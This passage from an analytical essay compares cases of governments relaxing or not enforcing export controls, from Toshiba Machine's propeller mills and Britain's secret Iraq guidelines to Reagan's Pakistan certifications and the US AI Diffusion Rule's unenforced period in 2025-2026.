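Soviet submarines had also been growing quieter for years. Researchers at Norway's defence research establishment estimated that their noise had fallen by about half every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, a submarine from 1987 would be roughly twenty times quieter than one from 1974 without any help from Toshiba. Three new classes, the Oscar, Kilo and Typhoon, entered service between 1981 and 1983. The shipyard had installed only two of the big machines by December 1983, so the machines can hardly explain how those submarines were originally built.

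The propeller was also not necessarily the loudest part of a submarine. Norway's chief of defence warned in 1985 that diesel submarines had become too quiet for listening equipment to find. Because diesel submarines have propellers too, Wicken infers that nuclear submarines were detected mostly by the noise of their machinery. The inference is rough, since nuclear submarines are bigger and faster, but the American navy also credited Soviet progress to many improvements, including new hulls and power plants.

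Soviet engineers probably knew how to design a quiet propeller before they bought the machines. They could also make one by casting the blades and having craftsmen finish them by hand, as American shipyards still largely did. They had earlier Western machines too. Kongsberg had supplied controllers for French five-axis mills between 1974 and 1976, some of them for the Baltic yard, and Toshiba Machine employees later reported seeing a French machine there cutting a sharply twisted propeller of the quiet type. American officials came to suspect that the yard made submarine propellers on the five-axis machines from the second sale, in which Kongsberg had no part, and used the nine-axis ones for aircraft carrier propellers.

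Walker's spying and the machine sales are compatible explanations for the new generation of quiet submarines, though they are sometimes treated as rivals. Soviet planners learned from the spying why they needed better propellers, and the machines helped to make them. John Lehman, the Navy Secretary, held the Walker ring responsible "in no small measure" for the quieter submarines.

The most plausible estimate of the harm came from Norwegian officials and their defence research director, who said that the Soviet Union already knew how to make good propellers and that the machines let it make them faster, for a fleet of some 300 submarines. Faster production still mattered, because American policy aimed to preserve a lead measured in years, but it was far less harmful than a twentyfold reduction in noise would have been. Everyone who gave a figure also had an interest in the result. *The Toshiba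 Case* reports that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines, while Norway and Japan wanted to avoid sanctions and claims for compensation.

### Three readings of MITI's conduct

Fraud accounts well for the licences of 1981 to 1984 but less well for MITI's conduct in 1986, when the ministry had an insider's allegation and still relied on the word of the company accused. The false model number, the invented utility and the sealed statements support the most charitable view of MITI, that a determined company deceived an honest regulator. Norway's ministry was deceived in the same way, and Western intelligence services apparently noticed nothing until 1985. Officials outside Japan were also slow to believe the allegations. When the CIA first told a senior Pentagon official about Kongsberg, he replied that he knew the company and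 that it was clean. Johan Jørgen Holst, the Norwegian defence minister, said his own government had been sceptical because earlier American accusations had turned out to be unfounded.

Neither a shortage of staff nor weak legal authority convincingly fills that gap. MITI had few people working on export controls, and Nomos describes a system that depended on trusting firms to file truthful applications. But this was one case with a named seller, a named shipyard and machines the size of a house, and the police needed only weeks to establish what had happened. MITI's inspectors could not demand reports from C. Itoh or Wako Koeki, but the court convicted Toshiba Machine in 1988 under the law as it stood before the reform.

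The harshest reading is that MITI promoted exports and preferred not to know about illegal ones. A police official told the Monitor that when his agency asked whether a company was selling something illegal, MITI "always said the thing was not against Cocom". MITI had also let the shipbuilder Ishikawajima-Harima sell the Soviet Union a floating dock for $48.6 million after Japan's Defence Agency warned of its military uses. In May 1987 the newspaper *Yomiuri* reported on a memo in which a MITI official explained CoCom's procedures to Toshiba Machine, and suggested that the advice helped the company evade them. This evidence is not conclusive, because the police official belonged to a rival agency and was speaking after the scandal, the Defence Agency's warning concerned a dual-use product on which ministries could reasonably disagree, and explaining the rules to exporters is part of a licensing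 ministry's work.

Norway's trade ministry had a similar conflict of interest. In both countries, the department that wanted more exports was also responsible for stopping some of them. Norway's trade minister attended the opening of Kongsberg's Moscow sales office in 1986.

The most likely account combines the first and third readings. Toshiba Machine obtained its licences by fraud, and MITI then chose not to check the company's story because doing so could only hurt an exporter and embarrass the ministry. On this account, MITI failed to enforce the rules in a single case. Calling that a silent reversal would require showing that MITI treated other credible allegations the same way, and the only direct evidence that it did is the police official's "always".

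MITI's file on the 1986 inquiry would be the most useful evidence. The ministry was a victim if Toshiba Machine forged the contract, shipping records and engineers' travel papers that officials asked for, but not if officials asked one question and wrote down the answer. A list of the tips MITI received before 1987, and what it did about each, would show whether it treated other firms the same way. It would be especially significant if MITI had pursued small trading firms on weaker evidence than it had against Toshiba Machine. The full text of the memo would settle whether the official was explaining the rules or how to get around them.

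Events after the reform might also have distinguished the second reading from the third. With 103 people, MITI should have kept enforcement strong if it had previously lacked only staff, but let it slacken when American pressure eased if it had lacked the will. But CoCom began dismantling its lists in June 1990, less than three years after the new law, which left little time to observe which happened.

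## Rules relaxed in secret: Iraq and Pakistan in the 1980s

Nobody outside MITI can be certain what its officials believed about Toshiba Machine in 1986. But the British ministers who loosened controls on exports to Iraq in 1988 wrote down what they were doing, as did the American officials who argued over Pakistan's nuclear programme. Both governments kept a strict rule in place while people inside them knew, or had strong reason to think, that they were no longer applying it as the public understood it.

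### Britain's guidelines for Iran and Iraq

Britain controlled exports under an emergency act of 1939, which let ministers decide what needed a licence without asking Parliament. In 1982 officials at the Department of Trade and Industry advised against replacing it, partly because a new bill would bring "contentious debate", according to the London Review of Books' *Scott Inquiry Report*. Export policy towards a particular country was therefore largely whatever ministers told their licensing officials.

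When war broke out between Iran and Iraq in 1980, Britain banned the sale of lethal equipment to both. In December 1984 it added four guidelines, which the Foreign Secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, announced to Parliament the following October. The text is in *Government Policy on the Control of Exports to Iran and Iraq* (1996), a paper the government issued in its own defence. Officials were to refuse lethal equipment, try to honour existing contracts, and scrutinise every application rigorously. Under the third guideline, they were to refuse other defence equipment that, in the government's view, would make either side significantly more able to "prolong or exacerbate the conflict".

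The guidelines had no legal force. MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam* reports that Howe later admitted one of their main purposes was to provide a formula for expressing and defending policy in public. Exporters were bound by the licensing law, but only ministers and officials applied the guidelines. If they departed from the guidelines, no one would have committed an offence.

### The junior ministers' agreement

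The Iran-Iraq war ended in a ceasefire on 20 August 1988. Eleven days later Howe told the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, that there would be considerable opportunities to sell defence equipment to both countries. But Iraq had been attacking its Kurdish population with chemical weapons, and in September Howe noted that it could look "very cynical" to relax controls so soon after condemning the attacks.

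Alan Clark at Trade, William Waldegrave at the Foreign Office and Lord Trefgarne at Defence, all junior ministers, discussed a new third guideline on 21 December. Under it, officials would refuse only equipment that would give "direct and significant assistance" to an attack that broke the ceasefire, so Iraq could buy mainly defensive equipment. A formal change needed the approval of their Secretaries of State and the Prime Minister, which the junior ministers never obtained. Instead, officials began using the new wording on a trial basis. In February 1989 Waldegrave's private secretary wrote that the minister was content with "a more liberal policy on defence sales, without any public announcement".

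A week later Iran's government called for the killing of the novelist Salman Rushdie, and ministers no longer wanted to relax any rules for Iran. In April they decided to keep the original guideline but interpret it flexibly for Iraq and strictly for Iran. Howe endorsed this approach on 3 May, according to the government's chronology, *The Guidelines* (1996), although the judge who later investigated found that no Secretary of State had formally approved it. The looser treatment of Iraq lasted about fifteen months. Ministers tightened controls in spring 1990 because Iraq had executed the journalist Farzad Bazoft and was found to be buying parts for a giant gun. That July a meeting chaired by the new Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, agreed to change the policy formally and tell Parliament. Iraq invaded Kuwait two weeks later, before any announcement.

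Members of Parliament had meanwhile been asking whether the policy had changed. Ministers' standard answer was that they kept the guidelines under constant review and applied them in the light of "prevailing circumstances", including the ceasefire. In some letters they went further and denied any change in policy. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1996), the opposition spokesman Robin Cook said that Waldegrave had signed 30 letters of denial in six months, 23 of them to members of his own party. According to Cook, the official who drafted them knew they were untrue and left the foreign service rather than write more.

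### Matrix Churchill

Matrix Churchill, a Coventry company, made lathes that could shape civilian parts or artillery shells. By the end of November 1987 British intelligence had firm evidence that Iraq wanted the company's machines for munitions. According to one set of reports, an Iraqi factory aimed to make 10,000 missiles and 150,000 artillery shells a year. The licence applications described the purpose of the lathes vaguely as engineering. Trefgarne's briefing for the December 1988 meeting said that £16.5 million of Matrix Churchill lathes were for making shells and missiles, according to extracts from the official inquiry in The Independent's *The secret shift in arms sales policy concealed by ministers*.

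In 1992 three of the company's directors stood trial for deceiving the government about what the machines were for. Customs and Excise, which decided for itself whom to charge, brought the prosecution. The directors' likely defence was that the government had known the truth, and that Clark had encouraged them at a meeting with machine-tool makers in January 1988. Customs never took this defence seriously, partly because it had strong evidence that the directors had made false statements. One director, Paul Henderson, had also been passing information about Iraq to British intelligence. Customs did not interview the Foreign Office and Defence officials who had handled the licences.

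Several ministers signed public interest immunity certificates, which ask a judge to withhold documents because disclosing them would harm the public interest. The judge read the documents and ordered most of them released, with sensitive passages removed. *The Scott Report* (Oxford University Press) recounts that when the defence cross-examined Clark in early November, he contradicted his earlier statements and admitted having been "economical with the actualité". The prosecution dropped the case on 9 November. The next day the Attorney General announced an inquiry under Lord Justice Scott, according to Hansard (1992).

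John Major, by then Prime Minister, told the Commons that the trial had failed because a witness changed his evidence, not because of the documents (Hansard, 1993). His supporters pointed out that the trial had continued for weeks after the judge released the documents. Cook replied, more convincingly, that the documents became decisive only when the defence could confront Clark with them, and that Clark had kept to his original account until then.

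The prosecution shows how dangerous an undisclosed relaxation can be for exporters. The directors had licences and believed that a minister wanted the sales, but Customs judged their conduct against the official policy, which was still the one Parliament had heard about. If the judge had accepted the certificates, the directors might have gone to prison without being able to prove what the government knew.

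### The Scott Report

Scott took evidence from 268 witnesses and published five volumes in February 1996. He cleared ministers of the gravest accusations, finding that Britain had licensed no guns, bombs or ammunition for Iraq and that ministers had not tried to send innocent men to prison. Little additional equipment seems to have gone to Iraq because of the relaxation. But Scott also concluded that the three junior ministers had agreed on a change of policy and that the government had deliberately failed to tell Parliament. He thought the overriding reason was "a fear of strong public opposition".

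*100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) lists two further findings on enforcement. Scott found that ministers approved lathes for Iraq knowing that it would use them to make shells, and that ministers and officials tolerated continuing breaches of the controls through Jordan, a route by which Iraq could obtain goods that Britain would not license to it directly. The finding about shells seems to concern licences earlier than those at issue in the trial. Ian Lang, the trade secretary, told the Commons on publication day (Hansard, 1996) that the ministers who approved the trial licences had not seen the relevant intelligence, and Scott agreed that this was not their fault.

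Ministers replied that they had reinterpreted the guidelines without changing them. Under the third guideline, the test was whether equipment would prolong or exacerbate a conflict. They argued that once the fighting stopped, only equipment that might help one side restart it could meet this test, and that the words "in our view" left that judgement to the government. The revised wording would have reduced their discretion to refuse licences. They also insisted that junior ministers could not have changed the policy, because their superiors had not approved a change.

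The argument about the ceasefire has some force, since the same rule can allow more when the facts change. Scott agreed that there was no longer a conflict to prolong, but concluded that the old guideline could therefore no longer be applied and that ministers had replaced it with a new policy. He dismissed the point about missing approval as "sophistry" because it treated a failure to follow procedure as proof that the policy had not changed.

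The government's own papers weaken its defence. The Foreign Office briefing for the December meeting said new wording would "allow the public line to catch up with current practice", which implies that the two had already diverged. The ceasefire applied equally to Iran and Iraq, yet from April 1989 ministers used the same sentence to justify strict controls on Iran and relaxed controls on Iraq. The government later said it had tightened controls on Iran for separate foreign policy reasons, but the letter recording the April decision described it as a "stricter interpretation" of the guidelines.

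Ministers said they made no announcement because it might have encouraged firms to apply for licences they could not get, and because foreign governments might have misread it. Both reasons are plausible, but Howe's worry about looking cynical fits Scott's explanation better. Scott nevertheless accepted that Waldegrave and his colleagues had "no duplicitous intention" and believed the guidelines were flexible enough to cover what they did. In March 1996 the government still maintained that the guidelines had not changed (Hansard, 1996).

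The British relaxation meets all four tests of a silent reversal. It covered a whole class of equipment for Iraq, ministers chose it, they set no end date, and the published guidelines stayed in place. It counts as concealed on the publicity scale because ministers told people who asked that nothing had changed. Officials carried it out by granting licences, so the sales were lawful unless the exporter had lied to get the licence.

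### The Pressler Amendment

Congress, not the executive, wrote the American rules on Pakistan. In 1979, after American officials discovered that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant at Kahuta, President Carter suspended aid under the Symington Amendment, a 1976 law directed at countries that started enriching uranium for weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States began sending aid to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. In 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to waive the Symington Amendment until autumn 1987, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), which publishes many of the declassified papers.

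The Pressler Amendment of August 1985 allowed Pakistan to receive American aid and military equipment only if the President certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one. Senator Larry Pressler recalled in his memoir that his text replaced a proposal by Senator Alan Cranston that would probably have cut off aid sooner. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* argues that the amendment favoured continuing aid. The wording supports this, because read literally it let the President certify even if Pakistan had enriched uranium to weapons grade and made every component of a bomb, as long as it did not have a complete device.

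American presidents certified every year from 1985 to 1989. Reagan's certification of October 1986 came as intelligence reports described "dramatic progress" towards a weapon, according to The Black Vault's *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a newspaper clipping from released CIA files. In August 1987 Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia, that American information showed enrichment above 90 per cent at Kahuta. Zia, who had promised Reagan to stay below 5 per cent, laughed off the charge and said that Washington would have to accept his word.

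None of this proved that Pakistan had a complete bomb, so Reagan's first certification may have been literally true. The second was a prediction that nobody could disprove when he signed it.

### The Pervez case

Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national working from a business in Canada, tried to buy beryllium, a metal used to help set off a nuclear explosion, and a special steel used in uranium centrifuges. American customs agents arrested him in July 1987 after he tried to bribe an official for an export licence. His notebooks included the words "my expert is procurement manager for nuclear plant". Inam ul-Haq, who managed the Pakistani company behind the order, left the United States just before agents could arrest him. Some journalists have alleged that the State Department tipped off Pakistan. Armacost told Zia that the department had alerted Pakistan's government to an urgent issue, but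 the declassified papers do not show what the warning contained.

In a similar earlier case, agents in Houston arrested another Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, in 1984 for trying to smuggle out krytrons, switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. He accepted a plea bargain and was deported, according to the History News Network's *Declassified State Department Documents Disclose Internal U.S. Government Debate*. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reports that an official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) suspected the State Department had influenced the outcome. State Department lawyers denied it.

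The Solarz Amendment of 1985 made such smuggling harder to overlook. It cut off American aid to any country whose government or agents illegally tried to export material from the United States for a nuclear explosive, unless the President waived the penalty. Within days of the arrest, ACDA's Norman Wulf advised in *Solarz Amendment Applicability to the Pakistani Procurement Case* (1987) that the facts met the amendment's tests. The State Department wanted to review the evidence first, and its lawyers asked whether the President could wait for the criminal trial to finish. Representative Stephen Solarz, the amendment's sponsor, said that Congress expected the President to act once the evidence made a violation more likely than not. ACDA's director, Kenneth Adelman, feared that the lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the law.

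A jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts on 17 December 1987. The same day, Reagan told Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Twelve days later Morton Abramowitz, the State Department's intelligence chief, wrote in *Pakistan—Pervez Case and Solarz Amendment* (1987) that the smuggling network could not exist without Pakistani government "approval, protection, and funding". In January 1988 Reagan acknowledged that the Solarz Amendment applied and waived it in the same decision, citing the "common defense and security". James Leach, a Republican congressman, had said at a hearing the previous July that such a severe penalty made a waiver "virtually inevitable", and had suggested partial cuts in aid instead.

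Pervez later won the right to a new trial because of a Supreme Court decision on entrapment. He pleaded no contest to the beryllium charge and left prison in April 1990.

### The argument for certifying

Officials who wanted to continue aid argued that the war in Afghanistan mattered more. Talks with the Soviet Union were at a critical stage in 1987, and the State Department feared that Moscow would have less reason to settle if Washington seemed unable to work with Pakistan. Australian and British diplomats in Islamabad thought Pakistan would seek an accommodation over Afghanistan if American aid stopped. Reagan also argued that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from building a bomb, presumably because it gave Washington influence and made Pakistan feel more secure.

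Adelman thought aid without conditions wasted this influence. He wanted Reagan to delay certification and waive the Solarz penalty only if Pakistan stopped smuggling and accepted verifiable limits on enrichment. Wulf warned after the verdict that the relationship was unlikely to survive the end of the Afghan war unless Pakistan showed real nuclear restraint.

The Afghan argument for aid was stronger than the nuclear one. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, as the administration had wanted, but its own information showed Pakistan breaking its promise on enrichment while aid continued. Cutting off aid would not necessarily have stopped the programme. The 1979 suspension had not, and Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon in 1998, eight years after aid was cut off again. Adelman's plan might have won some limits on enrichment, but nobody tried it.

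In October 1989 President Bush signed another certification, published as the *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1989). In 1990 he "could no longer certify", as Pressler put it in the Congressional Record (1995), and 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered went undelivered. Many accounts connect this refusal with the Soviet withdrawal. That is plausible because Washington no longer needed Pakistan as badly, but Bush had certified once after the troops left. New evidence that Pakistan had crossed the line could also explain the change, and both explanations could be true. Only the intelligence Bush saw in each year could show how much each mattered.

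### Reinterpretation, certification and waiver

Reinterpretation was the easiest of the three methods to hide. British ministers changed the meaning of the guideline without publishing anything, so an MP who reread it would have found the same words. Certification was more visible, because the President had to sign a statement every year and Congress knew that aid was continuing. Members of Congress could doubt Reagan's certifications, but the intelligence that might contradict them was secret, so they could not show it to the public.

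A waiver is the most open method, because the President admits that the penalty applies and gives a reason for lifting it. Reagan's waiver appeared in the official gazette. Under the four tests it was not non-enforcement, because the Solarz Amendment allowed the President to waive the penalty. The certifications are harder to classify. If Pakistan had no complete device, Reagan and Bush applied the Pressler Amendment as Congress had written it, and the weakness was in the law. If they knew it had one, they kept the amendment from taking effect while leaving its text in force. In 1999 Congress removed some of this ambiguity by giving the President power to waive the Pressler restrictions (Congressional Research Service, 1999).

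Keeping the rule on paper also let both governments return to it quickly. British ministers tightened controls on Iraq in 1990 without publishing a new guideline, and Bush ended military aid to Pakistan by declining to certify that it had no nuclear device.

Customs officers exposed both cases because they went on enforcing the written law after other departments had decided that other aims mattered more. In Britain they brought a prosecution that put the documents before a judge, and the contradictions in Clark's evidence led to an inquiry with access to the government's files. Parliament received the full account seven years after the junior ministers' agreement. In the United States the undercover operation against Pervez produced public evidence within months and forced Reagan to decide openly on the Solarz Amendment. The internal memos emerged much later. Abramowitz's judgement that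 Pakistan's government had protected the smugglers became public in 2013, twenty-six years after he wrote it.

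## The AI Diffusion Rule, unenforced for eighteen months

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It was far more open than British ministers had been in 1989, when they said, if asked, that their Iraq guidelines had not changed. But the department did not say clearly how much it was dropping, so for a year exporters were unsure whether an older restriction on Chinese buyers still applied. Chinese companies may have used that uncertainty to buy chips the United States meant to deny them.

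### What the rule required

BIS put the AI Diffusion Rule into effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it two days later as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Exporters already needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to a list of countries that included China, Russia and much of the Middle East. The new rule required a licence for every country but exempted sales that BIS considered safe.

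The exemptions sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could order almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed shut out. The other countries, more than 120 according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), each faced a national ceiling equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Small orders did not count towards the ceiling, and data-centre operators that met security conditions could apply to build beyond it.

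The rule also created a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but only for the most capable models whose developers keep the weights private. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the whole scheme was meant to limit adversaries' access to the ingredients of advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

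Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 to comply with the rest. Both dates fell after President Trump took office, so his officials could easily drop the rule before exporters had to follow any of its main requirements.

### The press release and the missing replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before the first compliance date, the Commerce Department instructed enforcement officials "not to enforce the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule" (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*). BIS promised a formal rescission and a replacement but gave no date for either.

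Commerce called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation. It also objected that the tiers had downgraded dozens of friendly countries. Switzerland, Poland and India were in the middle tier, and Morrison Foerster says allied governments and industry both protested. In an article that also recommends Nvidia's shares to investors, Gayed argues that the ceilings pushed allied governments towards suppliers outside the United States.

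The diplomatic objection is the strongest of these, since the scheme needed the cooperation of countries it had ranked as second-class. But all of these are arguments for rewriting or repealing the rule, and they do not explain why Commerce left it in the regulations for another eighteen months.

BIS said in the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda that it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI technology. But the instruction to staff covered the whole rule, including parts BIS wanted to keep, and that mismatch caused much of the trouble that followed.

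On 26 February 2026 BIS sent the replacement, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House office that reviews regulations before publication (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). BIS withdrew it fifteen days later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The reviewing office does not normally publish reasons for a withdrawal. Officials may have disagreed about the contents, or the White House may have wanted to avoid a new chip rule while negotiating with China, but both explanations are guesses.

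Non-enforcement would have lasted about ten months if BIS had published the rule in March. Instead it continued, and Pillsbury told clients they were left to make risk-based decisions about complying.

### How a 2023 requirement dropped out of sight

The first American chip controls depended on the shipment's destination, so a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip into China could still buy one through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS closed that route with a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule required exporters to get a licence to sell advanced chips to any company, wherever it was located, if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.

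BIS wrote this headquarters requirement as an end-user control in section 744.23 of the export regulations. It covered the most powerful chips and the category just below them.

The AI Diffusion Rule then made the separate requirement redundant for the top category. Because the rule required a licence for every sale of these chips anywhere in the world, a sale to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed one too. BIS therefore moved the requirement for those chips into section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide provision, and left the requirement for the less powerful chips where it was.

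The order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule came four months later. The licence requirement for selling top chips to that Malaysian subsidiary was in a paragraph from the Diffusion Rule, so the obvious reading of the press release was that BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement. The requirement for weaker chips was in the old section, which the press release did not touch. On this reading, a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia needed a licence for the weaker chips but could buy the best ones freely.

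| Period | Where the requirement for top chips sat | What BIS had told exporters | Did a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Nowhere | Controls depended mainly on destination | Generally no |
| 17 November 2023 to 12 January 2025 | Section 744.23, for end users | The requirement applied | Yes |
| 13 January to 12 May 2025 | Section 742.6, worldwide provision | Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the new rule | Yes |
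| 13 May 2025 to 30 May 2026 | Section 742.6 | Staff would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Yes in law, unclear in practice |
| 31 May to 18 November 2026 | Section 742.6 | The 2023 requirement had always applied | Yes |
| From 19 November 2026 | New rule | Malaysia itself needs a licence too | Yes |

On 31 May 2026, BIS told exporters who had asked that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. It reasoned that the non-enforcement policy had never covered the requirement, which was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS also described its 2025 announcement as a decision not to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements", whereas the instruction that Baker McKenzie had quoted a year earlier referred to the rule as a whole. Without the word "new", exporters had to guess whether the non-enforcement policy covered Chinese subsidiaries, which the 2026 wording excludes.

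Law firms described the guidance differently. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) said BIS had closed an ambiguity created by the rollback of the Diffusion Rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* treated the requirement as having stayed fully in force despite the 2025 announcement.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that some officials denied there had been a gap at all. The law did still require a licence throughout that year, but all the other requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule also remained law, and BIS had said it would not enforce them. Whether there was a gap in practice depends on whether BIS would have acted against a company that sold to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence. BIS could help settle this by publishing how many licence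 applications it received for such sales between May 2025 and May 2026, and how many cases it opened.

The officials can also point out that nobody should have read the press release so literally. The worldwide provision had absorbed the older list of restricted countries, so an exporter who applied the press release word for word could have shipped top chips directly to China. BIS clearly did not intend that, since in January 2026 it published new terms for licensing chips to China. A careful exporter might have seen that BIS did not intend to exempt Chinese subsidiaries either. Still, BIS had a year to clarify this, and the guidance it eventually issued was only about a page long.

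The guidance was more lenient toward buyers than sellers. It let data-centre operators keep using their chips but directed exporters to BIS's voluntary self-disclosure process, in which companies report their own violations in the hope of a lighter penalty. A seller that had relied on the press release therefore had to decide whether to report a sale that BIS might never otherwise have found.

### How many chips went through the gap

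Nobody has published a count of the chips involved. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, refers to an "untold number" and says the total is unclear. Its main evidence is that orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate, had surged over the previous year.

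That evidence is weak because, as FDD itself notes, data-centre construction in the region was booming. American cloud companies and local operators were building there too, and a regional total does not separate their orders from those of Chinese subsidiaries. Trade statistics record a shipment's destination country, not the nationality of the buyer's parent company. BIS would also have no licence application for a sale that the exporter believed did not need a licence. Chip sellers and server makers have the best records but little reason to publish them.

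FDD also infers from the assurance to data centres that American firms had made unlawful sales. BIS may have known of such sales, since it would have had less reason to protect operators if no unlicensed chips had reached them. But it could have added the assurance as a precaution, to stop operators from shutting down equipment whose history they could not check. Neither reading supports FDD's description of the breach as "likely significant".

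The length of the gap is uncertain. Tech Times put it at eighteen months, but only about twelve and a half months passed between the press release and the guidance. Counting from January 2025, when BIS moved the requirement, gives sixteen and a half months, but for the first four of those, exporters had no reason to think that BIS had suspended anything.

A count of the chips would still overstate the effect on Chinese AI. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent the same chips from data centres that others owned, in Malaysia or elsewhere, and BIS had long held that its rules did not cover such rentals. Some of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought probably replaced chips they would otherwise have rented. The gain to Chinese developers was the advantage of owning chips over renting them. An owner can keep its work more private and does not depend on a landlord who might cut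 off access.

### What BIS restored and added in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in the same interim final rule that imposed its new controls on remote access. Agencies often use interim final rules for emergencies, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

BIS removed the national ceilings, the tiers, the authorisation scheme for data centres that depended on them, and the control on model weights. It kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide application of American law to foreign-made advanced chips, both parts of the Diffusion Rule that it had officially not been enforcing. Without the second provision, a chip sent directly from Taiwan to Malaysia could escape the new licence requirement.

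Morrison Foerster describes the older requirements for countries such as China as "restored", which suggests how much the Diffusion Rule's worldwide provision had absorbed. The requirements for Malaysia and four other countries were new. The administration, which had rejected worldwide licensing, thus returned to licensing by country in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centres, but exempted American-owned buyers. Suppliers to those buyers must report to BIS monthly, from 1 December 2026 according to Gayed.

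BIS anticipated some ways around the control on remote access. Operators must add together the computing power of facilities that work as one network, so they cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. If an operator buys chips for permitted customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point. BIS will consider applications case by case.

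The requirement does not cover "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that online shops and social networks show their users. This exception may be hard to police because the large Chinese internet companies that need these systems also train language models, and both kinds of work can run on the same chips. To be sure the exception applied, an operator would have to know what its customer was computing as well as who owned the customer.

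BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make chips designed by other companies. These factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI processor unless they can show otherwise, and designers in certain countries now have fewer ways to help them show this. The change is aimed at Chinese companies that might order their own AI chips through intermediaries abroad.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security also warned foreign governments in the published text that it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion. It listed import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences. The new approach relies more on threats than the Diffusion Rule, which had tried to secure cooperation by offering more chips to operators that accepted security conditions.

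In the text removing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". Yet six months earlier it had told exporters that it was enforcing the headquarters requirement, which had been in a paragraph written by that rule since January 2025. The two statements are consistent only if the requirement remained separate from the rule after BIS moved it into that paragraph. BIS takes this position, but exporters could not have learned it from reading the regulations.

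### The dispute over earlier rentals

Many data centres outside China were already renting computing power to Chinese companies when the new rule appeared. BIS gave those above the threshold until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also described the control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which already required exporters to get a licence for chips "for" companies headquartered in China.

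Whether some past deployments were illegal from the start depends on the meaning of that "for". If a Malaysian company bought chips in 2025 to rent them to a Chinese developer, one could say that the exporter shipped them for the developer, and that the sale already required a licence. One could also say that the chips were for the Malaysian company, which owned and operated them.

Lawyers have good grounds for resisting that reading. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and repeated that view in 2014. The firm concludes that until November 2026 American export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers who could not have bought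 the hardware.

The House had also acted as if BIS lacked this power when it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill partly to a perceived gap in the bureau's authority. The bill does not prove that the gap existed, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has. But Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in similar terms. The committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes him on loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years", and people usually call something a loophole when the law permits it.

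BIS has a better argument for its authority over future sales. It can restrict what buyers do with the chips, as it has long done with other goods, and require a licence if a seller knows the chips will be used for a forbidden purpose. It can do this without calling a rental an export. This argument supports the control on new shipments but does not show that earlier rentals were unlawful.

Cloud operators already renting to Chinese customers would have a much stronger reliance defence than exporters who trusted the 2025 press release, because the 2009 and 2014 opinions had placed cloud services outside the rules.

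Few of them may ever have to use it. BIS has threatened future restrictions, which it can impose without proving a past violation, and courts have little power to review its decisions. An operator that expects to need more American chips therefore has a strong reason to apply for a licence by February, even if its lawyers disagree with the bureau's interpretation.

### Two changes made in the official gazette

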